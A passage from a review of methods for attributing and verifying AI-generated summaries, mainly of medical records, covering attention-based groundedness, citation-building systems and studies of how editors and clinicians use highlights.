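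Narrower questions have reliable answers. A gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all the usual methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For anything else, one can run the model on the changed input and observe the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a 5% change can move the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. Five runs have a 92% chance of finding such an effect when one input varies, but roughly 20,000 are needed when ten inputs vary together.

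A clinician with a specific doubt usually has far fewer cases to check. Replacing "azithromycin" with "doxycycline" in line C and summarizing the record again can settle the doubt more directly than any attribution score could, and it takes one run, or a few if the output varies. If the new summary still names azithromycin, the model did not take the drug from line C.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it leaves a simpler set of possible models than the prediction alone did. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for a model known only to be smooth, and SHAP is uninformative for a decision tree of unlimited depth. Both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. The analysis covers tabular data, so applying it to summarizers is an extrapolation.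 The paper also cites work showing that a developer can make explanations look harmless without changing a model's output.

One of their remedies is to guarantee that an explanation holds for every input in a neighbourhood. For a hospital record, a rough equivalent would be to reword or reorder the lines and check whether the highlight stays on the same lines. This would expose a highlight that depends on incidental wording, though it would not prove anything about untested variants.

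*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) considers the impossibility theorem unsurprising, because nobody should expect a simple list of scores to capture a very complicated model. Its own theorems show that scores for single inputs fail even for simple functions if just one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes scoring groups instead. For the hospital record, masking both allergy entries together takes one run and gives the full drop of 4. Finding which entries belong together in a record of several hundred lines is harder.

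## Finding unsupported statements and omitted facts

Even an attribution that passed every deletion test would show only which text led the model to write a statement, not whether the statement reports that text correctly or whether the summary omits something more important.

### Influence without support

In an example from *From Attribution to Abstention*, a radiologist reported that the fluid around a patient's right lung had decreased and that a small amount around the left lung was unchanged. Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, shortened this to "Pleural effusions stable or decreased". The model's attention was spread over the relevant source sentences, so highlights based on attention would have marked the correct text. But the summary omits which side improved, which a doctor monitoring treatment needs to know.

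In another example, a doctor diagnosed acanthosis nigricans, a darkening of the skin, during an online consultation. The model added that the condition is associated with insulin resistance and often linked to polycystic ovary syndrome, which might explain the patient's infertility. Neither the doctor nor the patient had mentioned insulin resistance or the syndrome. The diagnosis probably strongly influenced both additions, so a good attribution would highlight it, even though it doesn't support them.

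A low score doesn't show that a statement is unsupported. If the doctor had mentioned insulin resistance, the summary's statement about it would be supported, but the model might still have produced it from patterns learned in training. The doctor's remark would then get a score near zero.

Attribution, citation and entailment checking establish different things:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
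|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Which source text affected the model's output | Whether the output reports that text correctly |
| Source citation | Where a reader should look | Whether the passage supports the statement, and whether the model used it |
| Entailment checking | Whether a given text supports the statement | Whether the model used that text, and what the summary omits |

Entailment checkers are models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. They need only the two texts, so they also work with summarizers whose internals aren't accessible. If a checker is given only the cited passage and finds no support, either the statement is wrong or the citation points to the wrong place. Giving it the whole source removes that ambiguity, but a positive result then doesn't show which passage supports the statement.

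Checkers also have trouble with statements that combine several source sentences. "Allergic to penicillin; went home on azithromycin" follows from lines B and C of the hospital record only when they are read together. *Where did you get that?* found that SummaC, a score built from entailment between pairs of sentences, consistently rated extractive summaries above abstractive ones. The paper's explanation is that an abstractive sentence draws on several source sentences, so no single one entails it strongly. Such a low score may only mean that the summarizer paraphrased.

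### Finding a source for a finished summary

*Where did you get that?* appeared in 2025 but reports experiments from 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. It tests two ways of linking each summary sentence to source text for analysts, who cannot report anything without knowing where it came from. One method looks for source sentences that entail the summary sentence, and the other turns sentences into vectors and picks the source sentences most similar to the summary sentence. Three analysts judged the links for 30 sentences from human-written news summaries.

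The analysts rated the similarity method's links higher. But in 10% of their judgments they marked its links as contradicting the summary sentence, compared with none for the entailment method when each method offered one source sentence, and 7% when each offered three. The similarity method is prone to this error because sentences such as "went home on azithromycin" and "went home on doxycycline" are similar even though they name different drugs.

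The study also compared ordinary GPT summaries with a hybrid, in which a program called occams extracted important sentences and GPT rewrote them as a readable paragraph. On news stories, annotators marked a contradiction in 5.6% of their judgments on the hybrid's links, compared with 13.3% for the ordinary summaries. With 30 sentences and three annotators, that is 5 judgments against 12, out of 90. The hybrid also had a lower rate on reports about cyber attacks, but on messages about disasters both had 8.9%.

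Part of the hybrid's advantage comes from an easier search. The software looked for its sources only in the extract, which for news was typically about five sentences long, and showed the analysts the best three. Any matching method would look good under those conditions. But the hybrid also has a real advantage, because GPT never saw the rest of the source. Only the extract and what GPT had learned in training could have influenced the paraphrase.

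Most contradictions came from faulty links. Of 12 distinct contradictions in the machine-written news summaries, only two came from statements the model had made up or distorted. In one, the summary gave the length of a woman's marriage to an alleged gunman as the time she had known him. Many others arose because the linked sentence described an earlier or later stage of the same events. Medical records have the same problem, since a drug list from admission can contradict a correct statement about medication at discharge.

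### Using attention to flag doubtful sentences

The method in *From Attribution to Abstention*, called ClinTrace, uses attention weights both to find sources and to flag doubtful sentences. For each summary token, it averages the weights over all layers and heads and adds them up within each source sentence. The token's source is the sentence with the largest sum, and that sum is the token's confidence:

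confidenceₜ = maxₛ Σⱼ in s (average attention from token t to source token j)

If 0.004 of the attention from the token "azithromycin" goes to line A, 0.003 to line B, 0.021 to line C and 0.002 to line D, the method assigns the token to line C with a confidence of 0.021. The system cites a source sentence for a summary sentence when a large enough share of the summary sentence's tokens are assigned to it. The summary sentence's groundedness score is the average or maximum of its tokens' confidences, and the system withholds sentences with low scores for a clinician to review.

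The tests covered 1,662 online consultations, 257 of them with an image, and 1,603 chest X-ray reports. The two summarizers were Qwen3-8B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which had further training on medical data. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched each summary sentence to the source sentences it came from and classified it as supported or unsupported. The researchers checked a sample of 100 sentences by hand.

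For text without images, the table gives two measures of how well the citations matched Claude's. F1 accounts for both wrong and missing citations, and an exact match has neither.

| Summarizer | X-ray reports, F1 | X-ray reports, exact match | Consultations, F1 | Consultations, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2 | 75.6% | 88.5 | 60.6% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 97.2 | 92.2% | 94.1 | 58.2% |

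Asking the summarizers for their own citations gave F1 scores of 29 to 42, not far above random choice. Attention was clearly better at finding the passages that a reader would consider the source. But Claude judged the sources from the texts alone, so these figures measure agreement with a careful reader, not whether the cited sentences caused the output. The paper calls its attributions correlational and did not use masking to test them.

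Groundedness was much less successful at detecting unsupported statements. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. Groundedness reached 0.767 with HuatuoGPT and 0.586 with Qwen3. Comparing the vectors of summary and source sentences, which requires no access to the summarizer, reached 0.764 and 0.697. The better way of combining token confidences was also chosen for each summarizer after the results were known. With Qwen3, every way of combining them except taking the maximum scored close to chance or below it.

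The paper attributes HuatuoGPT's better result to its medical training. That is possible, but the paper compares only one model with medical training to one without, and HuatuoGPT is built on an older generation of Qwen, so the two models differ in more than their medical training.

Withholding the 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of fully supported sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of the 3,000 sentences in the sample, 1,150 were not fully supported. The 600 withheld sentences must have included about 490 of these, so about four in five withheld sentences were not fully supported. The other 660, more than half of the 1,150, stayed in the summaries without a warning. Even when the system withheld 60% of the text, almost one in five of the remaining sentences was not fully supported. With Qwen3, withholding up to 60% of the text raised the share of supported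 sentences only from 62% to about 65%.

### Whether attribution, groundedness and support are one signal

*From Attribution to Abstention* concludes that correct attribution, groundedness and support are "three views of the same underlying signal". If so, a hospital could check one of them and infer the others. The evidence is that HuatuoGPT's sentences were fully supported 63% of the time when correctly attributed and 42% when incorrectly attributed. For Qwen3, the figures were 58% and 42%.

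These differences show that the measures are only weakly related. Of the 2,477 sentences that HuatuoGPT attributed correctly, roughly 900 were not fully supported, so a clinician who trusted a sentence because its citation was right would be wrong more than a third of the time. Those 900 sentences made up about three quarters of all its faulty sentences. The correlation between correct attribution and full support is about 0.16, where 1 would mean that either one determines the other.

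This is because attention can be on the right words even when the model combines them badly. In the X-ray example, the sentence about the lung fluid had a groundedness score of 0.022, the same as the next sentence, which correctly reported that the heart and nearby structures were unchanged.

Groundedness may also partly measure a sentence's position. In the paper's four worked examples, the scores tend to fall from the start of the summary to the end, which the paper links to a known thinning of attention as a text gets longer. Models also tend to add their own interpretation at the end, as with the remark about polycystic ovary syndrome. Flagging the last sentence of every summary might therefore catch many of the same errors. The paper compared groundedness with similarity and random scores, but not with this rule.

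The labels are imperfect too. Claude marked the heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported in two of the examples, although it is harmless and had a high groundedness score. If Qwen3 often wrote such headings, these labels would have made its groundedness scores look worse than they were.

### Building the source link into the summary

A system can record its sources as it writes instead of searching for them afterwards. In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o first write a short program that lists which source sentences to use and whether to paraphrase, compress, merge or copy them. For the hospital record, the program might merge lines A and B with the instruction "state the allergy", then paraphrase line C. A separate call to the model carries out each operation, and the sentences given to that call become the citations.

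On summaries of several news articles, this method raised the F1 score for sentence-level citations from 55.2 to 90.0, compared with asking the model to cite as it wrote. It also cut the share of sentences without a citation from 32% to zero. Citations were checked for correctness with an automatic entailment test. ROUGE-L, which measures similarity to human summaries, hardly changed (from 20.0 to 19.3), but it fell from 39.9 to 32.3 on one set of long answers to questions.

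Wan and colleagues describe their citations as contributive, meaning that they identify the text that led to the output. This is largely justified while the program is producing the summary, because each operation receives only its own input sentences. However, the model that writes the program is given the whole source, and the instructions it adds can carry information from sentences that the program does not cite. If an instruction were "state the allergy and that the patient went home on azithromycin", the resulting sentence would depend on line C while citing only A and B.

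The method can also be applied to finished texts, by asking the model for a program that would reproduce a given answer. This was much better than simple prompting at finding the sentences that human annotators had marked (F1 of 47.4 against 7.8). However, the test used reference answers that the model had not written. The program shows one way to produce a text from the source, which is useful for checking the text, but it can't show how another model produced that text.

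Recording an operation's input does not guarantee that its output is correct. A check of individual operations on two question-answering datasets found that 14% and 4.5% of the outputs did not follow from their inputs. Generating five alternatives for each faulty output and taking the first that passed the check reduced these shares to 12% and 3%.

Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, makes this distinction explicit with a system called CAMS, for summarizing several documents at once. It works in these steps:

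1. A language model breaks each document into small claims and copies out the passage behind each one.
2. Ordinary string matching finds the copied passage in the document. The system drops any claim whose passage it cannot find.
3. The system merges claims that entail each other and marks those that contradict each other.
4. It selects the claims for the summary, and the language model rewrites them, ending each sentence with the labels of the claims it used.
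5. An entailment checker compares each sentence, and each fact within it, with the cited passages. The system tries to repair a failed sentence up to twice, then drops it.

Every remaining sentence has a working link to a specific passage, however badly the models perform, because the links come from a stored table. But the linked passage may not support the sentence. The language model can misread a passage, fill in the wrong name or date, or merge two claims that differ slightly, and the checker can miss the mistake. String matching can also find the right words in the wrong place.

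For news summaries, Guan compared CAMS with a model that cites whole passages as it writes and with *Attribute First*, a method that selects source passages before writing:

| System | Citations that pass the automatic check | Claims that people judged fully supported | Time to check one claim | Time to produce a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing passages while writing | 59% | 68% | 31 s | 10 s |
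| *Attribute First* | 76% | 82% | 14 s | 28 s |
| CAMS | 84% | 89% | 9 s | 75 s |

Three annotators judged 255 claims per system. Even with CAMS, 11% of the claims were not fully supported by the passages they linked to. CAMS also costs about eight times as much to run as the simplest system.

The nine-second checking time does not include looking for context, because annotators saw only the cited text and could not open the rest of the document. A citation of the word "pneumonia" without the heading "No evidence of:" above it would appear to confirm a diagnosis that the patient does not have. Shorter citations are faster to read partly because they leave out text that might change their meaning. All the experiments used English news, where such layouts are rare.

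CAMS handles repeated facts better than most attribution methods. It would merge the nurse's and the physician's notes into one claim with two links, whereas masking one line at a time gives both a score of zero. When people had marked support in at least two documents, CAMS found 64% of those sources and *Attribute First* found 38%. Without the merging step, CAMS found 31%.

In a separate test on 245 news stories, it reported both sides of 61% of the contradictions between sources, compared with 22% for *Attribute First* and 18% for the simplest system. A patient's record may likewise list an allergy in one place and no allergies in another, and a summary that includes only one of these entries without noting the conflict could be dangerous.

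Guan also tested a version of CAMS that added citations after writing instead of during it. Its citations were almost as accurate (79% versus 84%), but 11% of its sentences had no citation that met the required standard. The main benefit of recording sources during writing is therefore that every sentence has such a citation.

### How reliable human judgments are

Most of these results depend, directly or indirectly, on people judging whether a source supports a text. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unsupported. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether annotators follow this rule.

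Five language models judged every sentence in four collections of summaries. People had already labelled each summary as a whole. The strict rule scores a summary by the minimum of its sentence scores, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported one gets 0, while an average gives 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum. The labels correlated better with the average for all five models on two collections, and for three of the five models on the other two. With the largest model on the largest collection, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum.

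Mistakes by the judging models could also produce this pattern. A single mistake can turn the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the average only a little, so unreliable models would give the average an advantage even if the annotators were strict. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes this would take, then labelled 492 sentences themselves and found that every model made fewer.

The researchers also reviewed summaries that people had called supported but in which all five models flagged at least one sentence. Of the 78 sentences they checked, 61 were unsupported. The sample is small and the researchers did the review themselves, but it shows that approved summaries can contain plain errors.

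The problem also occurs within single sentences. In two collections where people had labelled each sentence, the labels again followed the average score of the sentence's smaller claims more closely than the lowest score. An annotator might approve "went home on azithromycin for five days" because the drug is right, although the record gives no duration. In medicine, errors in such small details are often the dangerous ones. Splitting sentences into separate facts before anyone judges them, as CAMS does in its automatic check, should reduce this risk.

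A more basic problem with the analysts' study was that its annotators disagreed. On the reports about cyber attacks, the three annotators with general knowledge marked 16, 3 and 0 contradictions, and the three security experts marked 1, 2 and 14. Both groups caught one sentence that had changed "likely" to "highly likely". Some disagreement was inevitable because the instructions had asked annotators to use their own judgment in unclear cases, but a contradiction rate of 8% or 14% still depends heavily on which annotators marked the reports.

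### Omitted facts

All these checks start from something in the summary. The Shapley value of zero for line D, the kidney test, is correct, but it can't show whether leaving the test out was safe, because that depends on what the next doctor needs to know.

Finding omitted text is fairly easy. Running an entailment checker in reverse tests whether the summary supports each source sentence. Systems like GenerationPrograms and CAMS also record which source text they used, so the rest can be identified as unused. In a long document, nearly all the text is unused, and the difficult part is deciding which omissions matter.

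When selecting content, CAMS gives more weight to claims that appear in several documents. This is sensible for news but risky in medicine, where a doctor may record a follow-up test only once. Checking for support can also create omissions, because the system drops sentences that it can't repair. When Guan applied the same checking step to the simplest system, the share of citations that passed rose from 59% to 64%, but the summaries' score for coverage of the source fell from 0.66 to 0.49. A summarizer can avoid unsupported statements by writing less, so a hospital that measures only support may favour summarizers that leave facts out.

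### Fact Omission Explanation

Panawenna (2025), in *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tries to use attribution to explain omissions. The method, Fact Omission Explanation, first scores each source token's influence on the summary, using either attention or gradient times input. It then selects the sentences whose average token score is below the document average.

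Next, a program called KeyBERT picks the 30 phrases of up to three words most similar in meaning to the whole document. The method discards low-scoring sentences that contain none of these phrases. Finally, a large language model receives the source, the summary and the remaining sentences, and writes about 100 tokens on which facts the summary omits and why.

Suppose the four lines of the hospital record have equal lengths and average token scores of 0.12, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.02. Only line D is below the overall average of 0.10. If "kidney function" is among the key phrases, the language model might write that the summary omits the kidney test because it focuses on the drug reaction.

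A low score does not mean that a fact is missing from the summary. Gradient times input can score both allergy lines near zero because either one is enough, and the method could then list them as omitted. The key-phrase filter is likely to miss the isolated facts that a summarizer also tends to miss. In a long record about a drug reaction, for example, KeyBERT may well pass over a single mention of a kidney test because it is not typical of the document.

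Panawenna tested the method on 50 medical articles from PubMed and a similar sample of scientific papers, all shorter than 2,000 words. The summarizers were BigBirdPegasus and LongT5, versions of PEGASUS and T5 for long texts. For comparison, the language model also wrote explanations from only the source and the summary. The measure was ROUGE-1 F1, which counts the words an explanation shares with source sentences whose key phrases are missing from the summary. Each cell gives the score with the method, then without it:

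| Articles and summarizer | Language model that wrote the explanation | Using attention | Using gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, BigBirdPegasus | ChatGPT-4o | 0.195 / 0.185 | 0.192 / 0.185 |
| PubMed, LongT5 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.173 / 0.173 | 0.167 / 0.173 |
| Scientific papers, BigBirdPegasus | ChatGPT-4o | 0.194 / 0.200 | 0.202 / 0.205 |
| Scientific papers, LongT5 | ChatGPT-4o | 0.192 / 0.204 | 0.190 / 0.197 |
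| Scientific papers, BigBirdPegasus | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.269 / 0.349 | 0.311 / 0.347 |
| Scientific papers, LongT5 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.280 / 0.335 | 0.313 / 0.337 |

The method clearly helped only in the first row. It did worst with Claude 3 Haiku, which Panawenna suggests may copy more words from the source without extra guidance. But on scientific papers the method also lowered the score with ChatGPT-4o, so Claude 3 Haiku is not the only reason for the poor results. BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words, favoured the method more often, though mostly by less than 0.01.

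Even the gain in the first row may have little to do with attribution. The method gives the language model sentences that contain key phrases, and the measure then gives higher scores for overlap with such sentences. When Panawenna removed the key-phrase filter and supplied all the low-scoring sentences, the result fell to 0.184 with attention and 0.180 with gradients, both below the 0.185 without any attribution. The experiment lacks a control that supplies key-phrase sentences regardless of their attribution scores. If that control did equally well, the attribution step would be unnecessary.

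Medical professionals also rated both kinds of explanation for five PubMed articles, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Question | With attribution | Without attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Are the facts correct? | 3.26 | 3.11 |
| Does it capture the key omissions? | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| Is it medically relevant? | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| Does it read well? | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Does it help decide whether to read the article? | 3.37 | 3.26 |
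| Average | 3.17 | 3.16 |

Panawenna takes the higher average as a sign that the method is worthwhile. The number of raters isn't given, but every score is a multiple of 1/35, which would fit seven people rating five articles. In that case, the two totals differ by 2 points across 175 ratings, and one person changing two answers by a point each could have erased the difference. The method also scored slightly lower on capturing key omissions, its main purpose.

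Neither the word overlap nor the ratings test whether the stated reason is why the summarizer left something out. The language model that writes the explanation receives the low scores of certain sentences but not the reason for them, so it has to infer one from the texts, as a human reader would. An explanation such as "The summary focuses on the drug reaction" sounds convincing, but the summarizer may have dropped the kidney test because it came last, or because summaries in its training data rarely mentioned follow-up tests.

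Rerunning the summarizer on an edited record could separate some of these possibilities. If moving line D to the top of the record makes the kidney test appear in the new summary, the line's position mattered. If the test appears only after someone deletes the allergy lines, the summary probably lacked room for both. Attribution could also help if the target score were the log-probability of an omitted sentence, such as "Recheck kidney function in one week", minus that of ending the summary at that point. Negative attributions for lines A and B would then be evidence that those lines caused the omission.

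## How editors, clinicians and other readers use highlights

Researchers can run deletion tests and entailment checks without readers, but in practice someone has to read the summary and use the highlights to decide what to check. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021) studied this with legal editors at Thomson Reuters in *Towards Explainable AI*. Only two editors took part, but they were real users of a working summarizer, and one of the two kinds of highlight came from the model's attention weights.

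### Two editors at Thomson Reuters

The company's editors, all lawyers by training, publish short summaries of what the plaintiffs allege in new court cases, which run from 10 to 100 pages. About six months before the study, the two editors had begun checking and correcting drafts from a summarizer. The model was a pointer-generator network, a recurrent model that can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. The company had trained it on 800,000 cases and the editors' own summaries. In a blind comparison, editors judged 75% of the model's summaries publishable with minor edits, against 88% of those by other editors (both ±10 points), so the company kept the human review.

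The study compared two kinds of highlight. Attention highlights shaded the whole case in blue, darker where the model's attention weights were higher. In a pointer-generator network, these weights also determine how likely the model is to copy each source word, so they affect the output more directly than most weights in a transformer do. Overlap highlights used a single shade to mark the source sentences that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary. They required no access to the model and would have looked the same if a person had written the same summary.

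In the first round, each editor reviewed 11 cases with attention highlights and 11 without. The cases that one editor saw with highlights were the ones the other saw without. Three weeks later they repeated the procedure with new cases and overlap highlights. This gave 22 reviews per condition, and the software secretly timed each one. The table gives median seconds per case:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
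|---|---|---|
| Attention highlights, both editors | 82.9 | 148.0 |
| Attention highlights, editor 1 | 73.3 | 131.7 |
| Attention highlights, editor 2 | 83.5 | 170.7 |
| Overlap highlights, both editors | 117.9 | 119.5 |
| Overlap highlights, editor 1 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Overlap highlights, editor 2 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

Attention highlights reduced the time per case by a median of 37%, while overlap highlights did not save time. Both editors were faster with attention highlights, and a difference of this size over 22 cases is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018). But the calculation treats the cases as the sample, so it supports a conclusion about how these two editors would do on similar cases and provides very little evidence about other editors.

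The comparison between the two kinds of highlight is even weaker, because the editors used them in different rounds and on different cases. Without any highlights, editor 1's median time fell from 131.7 seconds in the first round to 72.2 in the second, about as fast as with attention highlights. Easier cases or practice can therefore change the time as much as the highlights did. Norkute and colleagues argue that attention highlights worked better because they represent the model's decisions more closely and match the way editors work. However, the attention highlights also used many shades across the whole document, while the text-similarity highlights marked a few sentences in one shade. Testing a graded highlight based on text similarity would help to separate these explanations.

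Norkute and colleagues left measuring the quality of the edited summaries to future work. The cases in the first round averaged about 16 pages, so the 83 seconds editors took with highlights comes to about 5 seconds a page, including any editing, compared with 9 seconds without highlights. The editors were skimming in both conditions. With highlights, they may have spent less time on needless searching, or they may have skipped reading that would have revealed a mistake.

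The interviews suggest that some of the help was real. In the lighter blue passages, the editors found details that they added to the summary. In one case, the model had described an insurance dispute as a car accident, but it had attended to mostly the right passages, which helped the editor notice and correct the error. Overlap highlights were less well liked. One complaint was that it took extra time to make sure the single highlighted section was the right one. That is a drawback if the goal is speed, but the company employs editors to do this kind of checking.

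### What the shades of blue measured

One editor found it reassuring that the highlighted text mentioned no injuries, explaining that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". This inference is safe only if the model processed the whole case and gave noticeable attention to every injury in it.

The model read only the first 4,800 tokens of a case, where the allegations usually appear. Norkute and colleagues set the scores of all later tokens to zero, the same score as the least-attended word in the part the model read, so an injury on an unread page looks the same as irrelevant text. At roughly 300 words a page, 4,800 tokens is about 16 pages, so the model would have read most of a typical case in the study but only about a sixth of a 100-page one. The participants nevertheless took the many shades of blue as a sign that the system "did look at whole case", and they said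 this made its mistakes easier to forgive.

The inference is risky even for pages in the model's input. A model may leave an injury out of the summary because it gave little weight to the passage that describes it. That passage would then be pale or white when the editor most needs to see it.

The colours also depend on how the software processed the attention weights. The network produces one weight per source word for every word of the summary, and the software averaged these over the whole summary. Suppose a 50-word summary mentions an amputation once, and the source word "amputation" gets a weight of 0.4 at that point and zero elsewhere. Its average is 0.4/50 = 0.008. A word in the case's heading that gets 0.02 at every step averages 0.02, so it gets a darker colour than "amputation". After averaging, an editor also can't tell which statement in the summary a dark passage belongs to.

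Next, the software smoothed the scores over five neighbouring words and rescaled them for each case:

colour = (score − lowest score in the case) / (highest score in the case − lowest score in the case)

If attention is spread almost evenly over 4,800 tokens, each token gets about 1/4,800 = 0.00021. If the average scores range from 0.00020 to 0.00022, rescaling turns the lowest into 0, the highest into 1, and 0.00021 into 0.5. A 10% difference in attention then covers the full range from white to the darkest blue, so the case has dark patches even though attention is nearly even. In another case the highest score might be 0.02, about 90 times as high, and it would get the same blue.

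For cases longer than 4,800 tokens, the result also depends on whether the software assigns zeros to unread text before or after rescaling the scores, which Norkute and colleagues do not specify. If it does so before, the lowest score is 0, and every word in the read part of the evenly attended case gets a colour value between 0.91 and 1. The first 16 pages would look uniformly important and the rest blank. The software rescaled the page index in the same way, using each page's average score, so some page always had the strongest colour.

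### How people misread coloured words

Readers can also misjudge a score that the software displays correctly. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 short reviews each. The words were highlighted in random intensities of red, and the workers rated how important a given word had been "to the model" from 1 to 7. The colour was the only information about the model, so nothing else should have affected the ratings.

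The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were lower in longer sentences, and they depended on how a word's colour compared with that of the other words in its sentence. Emotionally strong words got higher ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly rated how important the word would have been to them, which is an easier question. Ratings also rose gradually over the session.

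A word's position in the sentence made no detectable difference in the English study, but it did in a second study, in which 25 German speakers saw colours for a fact-checking task. Word length had an effect in both studies and in a third, which used real integrated gradients scores instead of random ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the word-length effect with SHAP values and longer texts from Wikipedia.

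These participants were not experts, and they judged single words rather than checking a document. In "No evidence of pneumonia", "No" reverses the meaning but has the smallest coloured area. If clinicians have the same tendency as the participants, they might underrate it even if it has the highest score.

Some participants also treated a very light colour as no colour, so a word with a small score seems to have had no influence. This is a problem for any display that uses pale shades to convey information, as the one at Thomson Reuters did. Replacing the colours with a small bar above each word removed the effect of word length, but most of the other distortions remained. Schuff and colleagues also tried adjusting the colours to cancel out the predicted errors. This removed the drift over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

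### Faster decisions and missed errors

The editors' speed is a benefit only if they caught as many errors as before. *HoT* (2025) measured both speed and errors, in a different task. HoT, or "highlighted chain of thought", prompts a model to mark the facts in a question and the places in its answer that use them. The model writes these marks itself, so they are not measured attributions, but a reader sees much the same display, with coloured source text linked to coloured output.

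In this experiment, 63 students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with at most two minutes per answer. Half saw highlights in the proportions that random assignment produced, and the others saw the same answers without them:

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers that users accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
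| Wrong answers that users rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights made users quicker and more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. Individual results varied widely, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The paper notes that models are right more often than wrong, and estimates that highlights would improve users' overall accuracy on real collections of questions. The figures in the table suggest this holds if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong.

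However, overall accuracy can improve even as users make more of the errors that matter most. Among 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, users with highlights would wrongly reject about 140 correct answers instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28. Their total mistakes would fall from 219 to about 185. In a hospital, accepting a wrong drug name can harm a patient, while rejecting a correct statement usually means only checking the record.

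Explanations that readers can open and check may work better than ones they only look at. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with a model's answers, some right and some wrong. Supporting details made people rely more on the answers, whether right or wrong. Clickable sources made them rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with supporting details. People also relied less on wrong answers when the supporting details contradicted each other. A highlight resembles the supporting details if the reader takes the colour itself as a reason to believe the statement, but it works more like a source if the reader goes on to read the coloured passage.

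How readers use highlights depends partly on how reliable they find them. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* (2019), crowd workers classified documents with highlights of varying quality. Completely correct highlights made them faster on two of three document collections, but their decisions were no better than without highlights. When every highlight was wrong, workers apparently learned to ignore them. A mixture of good and bad highlights, which is what real attributions usually provide, could slow workers down more than uniformly bad ones.

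Users' opinions of highlights are not enough to show whether the highlights help them. In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), most participants who saw SHAP highlights found them helpful, but judging by their performance on the task, the highlights did not help.

### Professionals checking generated text

Recent studies with clinicians, lawyers and financial analysts mostly use source links or warning flags rather than attributions. These studies show how professionals check generated text, and therefore what highlights would need to help them do.

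In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) let 46 clinicians click on any sentence of a summary to open the original note at the matching line. The clinicians rated the interface 86 out of 100 for usability and liked being able to check only the statements that mattered to them. The study did not measure speed, accuracy or the detection of errors. The software chose the matching line by text similarity and classed a summary sentence as "verified" if the similarity reached 0.70. Two sentences can be very similar and still name different drugs, so a summary sentence with the wrong antibiotic could be classed as verified. The interface also showed only one source line per statement, so for "Allergic to penicillin" it would show the nurse's note or the physician's, but not both.

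*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) tested eight physicians, who answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients using either the record alone or the record and a summary with references to the original notes. The summary made no significant difference to time (9.5 minutes against 10.3) or accuracy (86.7% against 88.1%), although seven of the eight physicians said it would save them time. When they had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Those who used it more finished faster, with no loss of accuracy. The summaries were evidently good enough that relying on them did no measurable harm, so the result can't show whether the physicians would have noticed a serious error.

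Incomplete checking seems to be common in daily work too. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used generative AI for documentation, mostly ChatGPT, estimated that they checked 70% of its texts line by line. Almost two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31) and a survey can't establish causation. Both editors at Thomson Reuters reported more trust with attention highlights. If trust does reduce checking, a feature that raises trust without raising accuracy makes the summaries less safe.

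In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 generated reports that showed each section of text beside the matching chart. They found information easily, but the reviews took as long as before because the physicians were responsible for the reports and still checked everything.

Flags can also show what a summary leaves out. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had a language model score every source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covered it. Their system put a blue flag on source sentences that seemed important but missing from the summary, and a red flag on summary sentences that seemed unsupported. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with the flags. The share of omissions that either the clinician or the system marked rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and review time did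 not change.

That figure counts a flagged omission as found even if the clinician did nothing about it. With the flags, the clinicians' own marks covered 60.3% of the omissions, compared with 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. An automatic check showed that omissions fell by similar amounts in the edited summaries of both groups. The clinicians also corrected unsupported sentences about equally often whether or not the system had flagged them.

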